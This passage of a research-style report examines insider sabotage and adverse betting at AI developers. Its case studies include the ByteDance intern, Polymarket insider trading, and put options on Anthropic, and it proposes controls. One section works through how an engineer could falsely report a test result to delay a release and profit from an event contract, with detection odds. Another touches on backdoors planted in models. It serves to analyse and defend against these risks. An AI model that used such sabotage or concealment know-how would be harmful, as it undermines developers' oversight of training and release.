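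The bet failed, as Duronio's had, because the club's shares rose after the attack. Sergei W. had written letters in which supposed Islamists claimed responsibility, and BloombergQuint describes police following such leads without result. His trades helped expose him. According to MyJoyOnline, the German broadcaster ARD reported the unusual purchases the next day and said the buyer must "either have been extremely inexperienced or expecting a sharp fall in prices". Investigators also had information from the finance sector and from a bank that suspected money laundering. He denied wanting to hurt anyone, but the court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

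Duronio and Sergei W. both bought conspicuous numbers of put options just before they attacked. Someone who built up a position slowly, or had a friend hold it, would be harder to spot. Investigators are more likely to catch careless traders, so these two cases probably make such schemes look easier to detect than they are.

### The St Jude short

People can also profit from a company's trouble without causing any damage. In 2016 MedSec, a cybersecurity start-up, found what it said were dangerous flaws in heart devices made by St Jude Medical. Fierce Healthcare's *St. Jude devices vulnerable to cyberattack say Muddy Waters, MedSec* reports that MedSec first took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, under a deal that paid MedSec more if Muddy Waters profited. Muddy Waters shorted St Jude's shares and then published the claims on 25 August.

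St Jude's shares dropped about 8% at first and finished the day down nearly 4%. By the following Monday they were only 3% below their pre-report price, according to Fortune (2016). Abbott Laboratories had already agreed to buy St Jude at a higher price, which may have limited the fall. A bet like this can earn much more if it is closed within hours than if it is held into the next week.

Fortune's *St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reports that St Jude sued both firms, accusing them of deliberately spreading false and misleading information to push down its share price. Some outside experts also attacked the report. But at least part of what Muddy Waters published was true. Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* comes from a member of an independent team that confirmed some of the alleged flaws, and the US Food and Drug Administration later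 issued a recall for many of the devices.

The two firms revealed existing weaknesses, so they did not commit sabotage. Mitts and Talley argued in 2019 that outsiders who trade on a genuine flaw and then expose it would face little scrutiny under US law. Such traders have not spread false information, and they owe the company no duty of confidence. An employee normally owes that duty and could face insider-trading charges for the same trade.

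An employee who has bet against an AI developer may find it easier to reveal a real flaw than to cause one. Revealing a flaw requires no tampering, so two-person approval of code changes would not prevent it. The employee would also publicize the flaw deliberately, so the news is more likely to reach investors than it was at UBS.

A disclosure might benefit the public even if the person making it stands to profit. An employee who warns of a dangerous model while holding put options on the employer's stock could be right about the danger, but would have a reason to exaggerate it or to delay the warning until the bet was in place. A ban on betting against the employer would remove that reason without preventing the warning.

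## The ByteDance intern case: sabotage of a model-training project

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of disrupting the training of its AI models. It later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The intern, Tian Keyu, denied wrongdoing at the time. He has since admitted shutting down a colleague's program, and a court has ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. Nobody has reported that he held an adverse position. The case is evidence of what an insider at an AI developer can disrupt, but not of whether a bet would tempt anyone to try.

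### ByteDance's accusation

In an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November 2024, ByteDance alleged that Tian had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training tasks because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (智东西, *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元*, 2026). Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reported that the company also informed Tian's university and two Chinese business-ethics associations. Tian kept denying the accusation, and an unnamed source told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that this was why ByteDance went to court.

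Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* that the court accepted the case on 25 November. Besides the 8 million yuan, ByteDance wanted 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, two journalists who covered the suit, noted that Chinese companies often sue their employees but that it was unusual to sue an intern, and for so much money.

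### How large was the damage?

Rumours about the case spread on WeChat in October 2024, before ByteDance commented publicly. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) describes online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips on which developers train models, and had cost millions of dollars. Other versions put the loss above $10 million. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* gives, in English, the company's statement that the intern had interfered with one research project of its commercial technology team but had not affected commercial projects, online business or its large models.

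Some news outlets repeated the rumours anyway. Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, ran under a headline that gave $10 million in damages as fact. Futurism repeated an anonymous commenter's unconfirmed claim that the code had ruined several months of the team's research.

The lawsuit is a better guide to the loss, though not a neutral one. Legal experts told Chinese media that the $1.1 million claim matched ByteDance's direct losses, including wasted computing power, according to TechNode. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, that sum would pay for 550,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 375 GPUs throughout June and July, which is a plausible number for one research project. The rumoured 8,000 GPUs would have used the same number of GPU-hours in less than three days.

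eWeek took the suit as a sign that Tian may have caused more damage than ByteDance first indicated. He may have, but a company that sues has reason to claim as much as it can support, so the true loss was probably no higher than 8 million yuan.

### The ruling and Tian's own account

The outcome became public only in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian about his new company and reviewed a written ruling. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, says the court ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages.

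The payment is one-sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. The company had also claimed its losses as an infringement of its rights, but the court based its order on the contract. A person can break a contract without meaning any harm, so the order does not by itself confirm that Tian tampered with code maliciously. Press accounts do not give the court's reasons. The court may have doubted ByteDance's estimate of its losses or taken a milder view of what Tian did.

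Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong but called it a "vigilante act" and said he had been retaliating in kind. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* instead reports that he thought other people's projects were less valuable than his own and wanted the computing power for himself. That version is probably a distortion, because it reached am730 through at least two other outlets and fuller summaries of the same interview contradict it.

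ByteDance's account clearly describes insider sabotage. Tian's account is closer to borderline, because he says he wanted the computing power, not the failure of his colleague's project. But he stopped the program deliberately and must have known that its owner would lose work. That is deliberate damage to the organisation's work, even if the damage was small and he thought he had a good reason.

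In both accounts, the dispute was about computing power. This fits the wider record, in which most saboteurs act on a workplace grievance. Tian apparently had no financial stake in the outcome, so trading limits and investment disclosure rules would not have affected him.

The intern would also have found it hard to win a bet on the sabotage. ByteDance's shares were not listed on an exchange in 2024, the project had no announced release that anyone could bet on, and the company kept quiet for about two months after the dismissal. Someone with similar access to a training run for an announced product would have had a better chance of winning such a bet.

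### An intern with a researcher's access

TechNode commented in 2024 that companies often give interns critical roles, and Tian is an example. He had been at ByteDance for three years. He was also first author on a five-author paper about image generation from ByteDance's commercial products and technology department and Peking University, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, within days of the court accepting ByteDance's suit against him.

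"Intern" was therefore a poor description of what he could do. A company that grants access by job title might have restricted him so tightly that it hampered a productive researcher, or trusted him as it trusted senior staff. ByteDance has not published what permissions he held, but on either account he could interfere with someone else's work, which his own research seems unlikely to have required.

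Junior staff may also have less to lose. An intern usually has a low salary and few or no unvested shares to forfeit, which lowers L, the loss from being caught, in the expected-gain formula. Career damage should raise L, but two years after his dismissal Tian had raised nearly $30 million from investors, who valued his ten-person company at $200 million. Few dismissed interns have an award-winning paper, as Tian did, so most would probably suffer more. Still, researchers with rare skills may reasonably expect another employer or investor to overlook much of their misconduct.

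### Deleting a company's data to free up space

Another Beijing case involved an insider who wanted computing resources, and this one ended in a criminal conviction. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In July and August 2024, his department told staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers and warned that they would lose access to the old one. Wang acknowledged the messages.

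On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his account, which still worked. He then ordered the deletion of files belonging to the company's AI games department and went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. By then 89 terabytes had been deleted, including training material collected over years and models the company had developed itself.

Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance run models on the company's computers without permission, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal.

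Wang wanted a private benefit, so his case is a little closer to sabotage for profit than Tian's is. But he gained from using his employer's computers, not from a fall in the company's value, so neither a full hedge nor a ban on short selling would have made a difference to him.

### Why sabotage can look like a bug

The company took 17 hours to notice that 89 terabytes of data had been deleted, even though a deletion that large leaves an obvious gap. Interference with a training run can be much harder to notice. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning team struggled to find the source of the disruption. This account is second-hand but plausible.

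During training, a program feeds a model batches of data and adjusts the model's weights slightly after each one. Staff watch a few summary figures, such as the average error, and expect them to improve. When the figures don't improve, the cause is usually innocent. A chip may be faulty, a file may contain the wrong data, or someone may have chosen a setting that makes the calculation unstable. Research projects are even harder to judge because nobody knows in advance how well a new method should work, so a disappointing result may just mean the idea was bad.

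Chance makes small effects hard to detect. Two runs of the same code can end with different scores because they start from different random numbers or process the data in a different order. Suppose scores typically vary by one point (a standard deviation of 1) and a fault lowers them by one point on average. One low score is then almost no evidence of a fault. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages of n runs each is √(2/n), so a team would need eight runs with the suspect code and eight without it for the expected drop to be twice the uncertainty. A team can do that many runs with a small model, but not when each run takes months.

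Even when engineers find the faulty line of code, they may not learn whether it was a mistake or sabotage, because the two can look identical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotage causes one in 1,000 failed runs. Investigators discover that a fault affected only one group's work, which they judge 20 times as likely under sabotage as under other causes. The chance of sabotage is still only about 2%. Then they learn that the person who introduced the fault had no task involving that code, which they judge 50 times as likely under sabotage. If the two clues are independent, the chance rises to about 50%. The stronger clue comes from records of who did what, and investigators could not have found it by examining the model.

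Research on a related problem supports this. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a US intelligence research programme about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers with a particular input. They found that models often develop similar weaknesses by accident. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows were taken in fields. Such accidents make it harder to tell whether a model has been attacked or is just flawed.

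The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can't see how they were trained. A developer investigating its own training run has the advantage of controlling the code, the data and the machines, but can use it only if it kept good records.

### What would shorten the search

The simplest measure is to require a second person to approve changes to shared training code. A rule of this kind might have stopped Duronio, and it would also give investigators a dated list of changes with two names on each. However, researchers change experimental code many times a day, and a busy reviewer may approve a harmful change that looks reasonable. Review also doesn't prevent someone from stopping another person's program, as Tian says he did.

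Logs deal with that better, because a system can record who started, changed or stopped each job, provided that everyone has their own account and the people whose actions are logged cannot edit the log. With such a log, ByteDance could have identified whoever shut down the other intern's program within minutes of a complaint. The log would not show why he did it, but investigators would know whom to question.

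Reproducible runs help a team find when a fault began. A team that saves the exact code, data, settings and random starting numbers for each run can go back to the last version that worked and test what has changed since. If there have been 64 changes, the team can test the version halfway through to learn which half contains the fault, and six such tests are enough to find the change responsible. This works only when the fault shows up reliably in a short test, so teams also need to save copies of the model at intervals during a long run and restart from one of them.

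Dividing up shared resources can prevent some of the damage. Each project can have a fixed allowance of computing power, and only its own members and a few administrators need permission to stop its jobs or alter its files. Anyone who wants more computing power has to ask for it. Fixed allowances might also have eased the quarrel at ByteDance, since a published allowance is easier to accept, or to challenge openly, than one that seems to depend on who grabs the machines. In Wang's case, the company had already decided to separate the two departments' servers and had announced the change three times, but a month after the last announcement his old login still let him delete everything.

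## Staff bets on AI developers: prediction markets and short positions

Tian and Wang disrupted their employers' work, but there is no sign that either of them bet on the result. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with making over $1.2 million in a similar way. Nobody has publicly accused either person of changing an outcome to win a bet, so the known cases at these two companies concern misuse of information rather than sabotage. They are still relevant to sabotage because anyone who can bet on a company's plans can also bet on their failure. Since November 2026, people have also been able to buy listed put options on Anthropic.

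### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff about the dismissal earlier in the year. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, so outsiders don't know whether the employee bet on a launch, a delay or something else.

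Polymarket records trades on a public ledger that shows the wallet, or account address, behind each one but not the owner's name. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched the ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, going back to March 2023. Its criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. The bets concerned Sam Altman's job as chief executive and the release dates of products such as GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser.

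In November 2023, two days after Altman lost his job, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. They made more than $16,000 and never bet from that wallet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, bettors using 13 wallets with no history staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 per wallet.

These patterns are suspicious, but they do not prove that OpenAI staff placed the bets. Altman's removal made news worldwide, which probably attracted first-time bettors, and some of them would have guessed correctly. The browser bets are harder to attribute to luck, but business partners, journalists and friends of staff may also have known about the launch. One person could also have controlled several of the wallets.

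When innocent bettors far outnumber insiders, even a fairly accurate filter can flag mostly innocent bettors. Suppose 5,000 wallets bet on OpenAI and 20 of them belong to insiders. A filter that catches 80% of the insiders' wallets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 16 insider wallets and about 50 innocent ones, so about a quarter of the flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, about three-quarters would be right. Press accounts do not give the error rate for Unusual Whales' method. The examples in those accounts are also all winning bets, and a fair test would include new wallets that bet heavily and lost.

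Neither example was an adverse position. An employee who bet on the browser's launch would have wanted the launch to go ahead, and one who bet on Altman's return would not have gained from harming the company.

### The charges against a Google engineer

Prosecutors have described the Google case in much more detail but have not yet proved it. On 27 May 2026 they unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian engineer living in Switzerland. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he used an internal tool to see confidential data on the year's most popular searches and then bet on the results on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly staked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and profited by about $1.2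 million.

*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that he allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to be the most-searched person, then placed new bets when Google's figures showed the singer D4vd ahead. Someone following the outcome would behave this way, and prosecutors do not allege that he altered the rankings.

It is unclear how many other employees could have done the same. According to the criminal complaint quoted in Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*, Google restricted the data to "only a limited number of employees", but Google told reporters that the engineer had used a tool available to all staff. Both statements could be true if Google meant only a few people to see the data but did not block others from accessing it.

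Google placed Spagnuolo on leave, and a judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for futures and similar contracts, has also sued him. It is seeking civil penalties, restitution and trading bans, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*.

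On 2 September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), another extract from WIRED, says the lawyers did not outright deny that he had made money from internal information. They argued that his bets were ordinary gambling, not swaps, a class of financial contract covered by the Commodity Exchange Act. They also argued that the US had no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the motion.

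If the court accepts the argument about swaps, federal commodities law may not cover many bets on company events, including bets on a model's release date. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, told WIRED that the question would probably reach the Supreme Court.

If the allegations are true, an engineer risked a successful career for $1.2 million. Others have risked their jobs for far less. *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026) describes an editor for a popular YouTube channel who lost his job after trading about $4,000 on markets related to its videos. This suggests that fear of dismissal does not deter everyone, even when the sums are small. But many people who would use a secret to win a bet would probably refuse to damage their colleagues' work, so the betting cases are weak evidence about sabotage.

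### From knowing an outcome to causing it

An employee who has bet on a delay commits sabotage by deliberately causing or prolonging it, which can take little effort. A reviewer might take an extra week to approve a release, or an engineer might notice a fault and wait to report it.

As with puts bought innocently, the temptation to sabotage can come after the bet. If an engineer bets on a delay because the project is behind schedule and the team then catches up, the engineer will lose the bet unless something else delays the project.

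Outside the AI industry, prosecutors have brought cases against people who bet on outcomes they knew about in advance and against people who caused the outcomes they bet on. They charged a US Army sergeant, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly made more than $400,000 from 13 bets and has pleaded not guilty (Gokmen, 2026, *Trial date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case*). Van Dyke took part in the operation (Grantham-Philips), so he may have had some influence over its success as well as advance knowledge. But he was betting that his own side would succeed, and the accusation concerns what he knew. His trial was due to start on 7 December 2026, and on 1 December the judge was still deciding what evidence to allow (Brush, 2026, *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers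 Relevant*).

In a baseball case that is closer to sabotage, prosecutors accuse Emmanuel Clase and another Cleveland Guardians pitcher of taking bribes to rig pitches so that gamblers could win bets on those pitches. In September, a judge refused to dismiss the charges (Atkins, 2026, *MLB Pitchers Strike Out On Bids To Nix Pitch-Rigging Charges*). The two sides were still arguing over evidence at the end of October (Bishop, 2026, *Key Witness May Be Out In MLB Prop Betting Trial*).

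A bet on a release date gives staff an opportunity similar to the one a bet on a single pitch gives a baseball pitcher. One bad pitch rarely decides a game, so the pitcher can throw one on purpose without much risk of losing the game or of anyone noticing, and the bet still pays in full.

### How a three-day delay could pay in full

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on 29 June. An event contract costs 25 cents and pays $1 if the release has not happened by the end of 30 June. An engineer who runs one of the final tests buys 50,000 contracts for $12,500. On 28 June the engineer falsely reports a strange result and asks to repeat the test, which pushes the release back to 2 July. The contracts pay $50,000, a profit of $37,500, and would have paid the same if the delay had lasted a year.

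Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and loses $10 million for each day of delay. A three-day delay costs it $30 million, or 0.006% of its value. If the engineer owns $1 million of its shares, they lose $60 in value. The engineer would need to own $625 million of shares for their loss in value to cancel the profit from the bet. Put options would be useless for this plan, because investors would barely notice the delay.

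The plan may fail. If the false report raises the chance of missing the deadline from 25% to 75%, the average payout is $37,500, and the expected gain after paying for the contracts is $25,000. If being caught would cost the engineer $2 million, as in the earlier expected-gain example, the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 1.25%.

That threshold is low, but the chance of detection might be even lower. Releases are often late, and a careful engineer should repeat a suspicious test, so the developer would have little reason to investigate unless it knew about the bet.

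The number of contracts for sale limits the profit. A large order uses up the cheapest offers first, so the engineer might pay an average of 40 cents instead of 25. The contracts would then cost $20,000, and the expected gain would fall to $17,500. The 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser put in about $300,000 in less than two days, so a launch market can sometimes absorb that much. Unusual Whales' figures do not include how far those bets moved the price.

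One person can usually delay a release more easily than bring it forward. If ten people must approve a model, for example, any one of them can hold it up. Bets on a delay are therefore more dangerous than bets on an early launch. But a bet on an early launch is also dangerous if the person who placed it tests the model's safety. That person would have a reason to ignore a fault, and releasing a dangerous model could do far more damage than releasing a safe one a few days late.

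### Rules on bets that the trader can influence

Polymarket now forbids users to trade on an event if they might have confidential information about it or could influence its outcome. It rewrote its rules to make this clear shortly before Grantham-Philips reported on the Google case in May 2026. The rule on influence would cover the engineer in the example even if the planned release date were public.

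This is a change from the company's earlier attitude. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had praised it in 2025 for giving people a financial incentive to reveal information. Informed bets make a market's forecasts more accurate, but if the bettor can change the outcome, the price may partly reflect what the bettor plans to do.

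Kalshi, a rival platform that the CFTC regulates, also bans insider trading. It suspended the YouTube channel's video editor for two years, fined him $20,000 and reported him to federal regulators. The fine was about five times what he had traded. That would be a strong deterrent if Kalshi caught a reasonable share of offenders, but nobody knows what share it catches.

The US Commodity Exchange Act prohibits fraud and price manipulation. Its fraud provisions can cover someone who misuses an employer's secrets, as prosecutors say Spagnuolo did. An employee who deliberately delayed a release to win a bet might also face a manipulation charge. The Act requires registered exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. A contract on a release date seems a poor fit for that requirement, because a few people at one company can decide the outcome. But Polymarket's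 main platform operates outside the US, officially through a company based in Panama, so the requirement may not apply to it.

Polymarket's new rule restricts who may trade, but the platform still offers contracts on decisions that very few people control. One contract, *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?*, let users bet on when the chip company's former chief executive would return. To enforce its rule on such a contract, Polymarket would need to know which bettors worked at Nvidia or had close ties to someone who did.

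Employers usually cannot see their employees' bets. OpenAI's stated policy bans the use of confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. An employee could try to get around that by betting on a delay using only public information, then causing the delay. A ban on all bets about the company would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to prove what the employee knew. A ban does not stop everyone, however. Beast Industries, the YouTube channel's owner, says it barred its employees from trading several months before it dismissed the editor. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Google case, advises companies to check whether their policies on personal trading cover event contracts.

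### Perpetual futures on unlisted developers

A pre-IPO perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that tracks the estimated value of a company not yet listed on an exchange. A trader deposits collateral and takes a long position to bet on a rise or a short position to bet on a fall. Traders with long and short positions usually make regular payments to each other, which help keep the contract's price close to the estimate. If a position loses too much, the platform liquidates it by closing it and using the collateral to cover the loss.

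Ventuals ran such markets for Anthropic and OpenAI on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading network. In late May 2026, open interest, the total value of contracts outstanding, was $7.80 million for Anthropic and $3.34 million for OpenAI, according to The Block's *Ventuals to compensate traders after pre-IPO SpaceX perps plunge 45% on Hyperliquid* (2026). Every short position has a matching long one, so short positions in Anthropic also totalled $7.80 million. If Anthropic's estimated value had fallen by 20%, short sellers would together have made $1.56 million.

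These markets were therefore small compared with what some staff owned. An employee with $1 million of Anthropic shares could have taken a tenth of the whole short side, $780,000, and still have lost money if the company's value fell, so the position would have been a partial hedge. Someone with few or no shares would have been net short with a much smaller bet.

The contracts were also unreliable. On 28 May a data provider sent Ventuals incorrect figures, and its contract on the rocket company SpaceX fell from $2,277 to $1,254 within half an hour before mostly recovering. Hyperliquid's data showed that 484 users were liquidated over 24 hours. An upward error could have liquidated a short seller even if they were right about the company. A saboteur would also have had to wait for news of the damage to reach whoever supplied the estimates.

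Ventuals has since shut down. The Defiant's *Hyperliquid-Based Ventuals Winds Down On-Chain Pre-IPO Markets* reports that Ventuals froze its OpenAI and Anthropic markets at their 24-hour average prices. The averaging makes it harder to profit from a brief price movement just before the freeze. The closure also shows that a contract without an expiry date can still end before the event its holder is waiting for.

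Other platforms have filled some of the gap. Polymarket now offers perpetual futures, including a pre-IPO category. *Hypercall launches 24/7 Anthropic-linked options market* (Lai, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares listed, that another Hyperliquid platform had begun offering puts and calls linked to the company. (A call, unlike a put, gains value when the price rises.) Banning staff from holding any position that gains from their company's fall is more practical than banning them from trading on particular platforms, because the company would have to keep updating the list of platforms.

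### Put options on Anthropic

Anthropic's shares listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83, and options on them began trading four days later. Cboe, Nasdaq and four other exchange operators planned to offer the options (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). About 500,000 contracts had traded by 3 p.m. on the first day, split evenly between puts and calls, according to CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record*. A standard US contract covers 100 shares, so the puts covered about 25 million shares, worth about $2.1 billion at that afternoon's price of $85.68. This market is far larger than the one Ventuals ran.

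The puts are also expensive, because traders expect the price to move a lot. CNA quotes an analyst who said that option prices implied moves of about 6% a day. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate price of a put that allows its holder to sell at today's share price:

put price ≈ 0.4 × share price × daily move × √(trading days left)

For a put with a month (21 trading days) left, this gives 0.4 × $85.68 × 0.06 × √21, or about $9.42 per share. The share price would have to fall 11% by expiry for the holder to break even.

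Duronio spent about $23,000 on puts before the attack on UBS. The same money would buy about 24 of these contracts, covering 2,400 shares. If sabotage knocked 10% off Anthropic's share price and the price stayed there until the puts expired, the puts would pay out about $20,600, less than they had cost. By the same kind of estimate, a holder who sold them immediately after the fall would make a profit of roughly half the stake, because buyers would also pay for the month remaining before expiry.

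Ordinary price movements could easily outweigh the effect of sabotage. On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell 13% to below $76, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was not immediately clear. By early December they were trading at $109.88, according to AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*. A saboteur who bought puts near the low could have damaged the company and still lost the whole stake.

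The size of the market makes a suspicious bet harder to spot. Twenty-four contracts would have been about one in every 10,000 puts traded by mid-afternoon on the first day. The puts bought before the Dortmund bombing stood out partly because few people normally traded options on a football club. But a broker normally knows its customer's name, and investigators can ask for the records. Investigators could more easily work out who had bought puts before a known act of sabotage than detect the sabotage from the trading.

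### Short sales and indirect positions

Short sellers must first find shares to borrow. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains* reported that the investor Dan Niles tried to short Anthropic after its shares jumped on their first day and again the next morning, but found none available. *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* later reported a rise in the number of shares sold short, so some investors did find shares to borrow.

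A short sale avoids the high price of a put, but the seller usually pays a fee to borrow the shares and must provide collateral. The seller can also lose much more. Someone who shorted 1,000 shares at $76 on 24 November would have been down nearly $34,000 when the price reached $109.88. The broker might have demanded more collateral or closed the position well before any planned sabotage took effect.

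An employee could instead bet against a listed company that owns a developer or has invested in one. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and options on its shares are easy to trade. But Alphabet also has huge advertising and cloud-computing businesses, so a failed training run would probably have little effect on its share price. Duronio had the same problem when he attacked one subsidiary of a large bank.

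Suppliers are a weak target for similar reasons. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, and if one of them cancelled an order, another might buy the chips. Some funds are tied more closely to a single developer. Options Analysis Suite's *Anthropic AI Lab Ecosystem ETF (ANTW) Options Chain* describes a listed fund that holds companies linked to Anthropic's growth and has options traded on it. If the fund's holdings fell by an average of 1% when Anthropic's value fell by 10%, a bet against the fund would have to be ten times as large as a direct bet against Anthropic to make the same profit, before the cost of the options.

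Shares in a rival are no more reliable, since bad news at one developer can hurt the others too. Many staff probably own Alphabet or Nvidia through broad funds, so a rule that treated every such holding as suspicious would produce many reports and very few useful leads.

| Position | Evidence of size | Who can trace it | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event contract | $309,486 from 13 wallets before one launch | Anyone can see a Polymarket wallet, but not its owner's name | The whole stake, if the event does not happen |
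| Pre-IPO perpetual future | $7.80 million open interest for Anthropic and $3.34 million for OpenAI in May 2026, both markets now closed | Platforms and investigators, through wallet records | Collateral, regular payments and the risk of liquidation |
| Put option on Anthropic | About 250,000 contracts by mid-afternoon on the first day | The broker, and regulators on request | Roughly 11% of the share price for one month |
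| Short sale of Anthropic | Limited by the shares available to borrow | The broker, and regulators on request | Borrowing fee, collateral and unlimited losses |
| Position in an owner, supplier or rival | Often very large markets | The broker, and regulators on request | A weak link between the damage and the payout |

Investigators can trace a wallet to its owner, though this takes longer than asking a broker for a name. The FBI followed the AlphaRaccoon account's cryptocurrency payments, and Polymarket says it also flagged the trader. Any of these bets is harder to trace if a friend holds the position for the employee.

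An event contract best suits an employee who can cause only a short delay, because the other bets pay off only if the company's value falls or a competitor gains. Puts offer much larger profits to someone who can do serious damage that becomes public, but that person faces a more determined investigation and would have to get past whatever controls protect the developer's most valuable systems.

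## Outside job offers and ventures: the OpenAI recording case and two theft cases

An employee who plans to join a competitor, or is building a company on the side, may profit from taking the employer's secrets, and perhaps also from its failures, without placing a bet. US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder at OpenAI while a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets from Google, where he worked while secretly involved with two Chinese companies. Elon Musk's AI company xAI accused Xuechen Li of taking its secrets before he left for OpenAI. The accusations against all three concern eavesdropping or theft, not sabotage.

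### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that someone had disguised it with toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Investigators believe it had been there since about 28 September.

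Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, was not authorised to enter the room, but surveillance cameras allegedly caught him near it several times. On 5 October he allegedly went in and checked behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions an image from 5 October as showing him planting the recorder, but the caption is probably wrong, because OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier.

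Police also found evidence in his online searches. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder and encrypt its memory card. They also say he used an AI tool to identify the rooms where executives met government officials and business partners.

Authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

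Prosecutors described a larger collection of recordings in a court filing on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, a Bloomberg report, says prosecutors had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be confidential terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

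Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, says the engineer had more than 160 hours of recordings and attributes them to a device in a conference room. If investigators have the dates right, the recorder behind the television was in place for at most 72 hours, so it cannot have produced them all. Either someone had put a recorder there earlier in the month, or much of the audio came from somewhere else. Some of it may have nothing to do with OpenAI, since prosecutors counted 540 recordings on one of his devices and described only dozens as OpenAI meetings.

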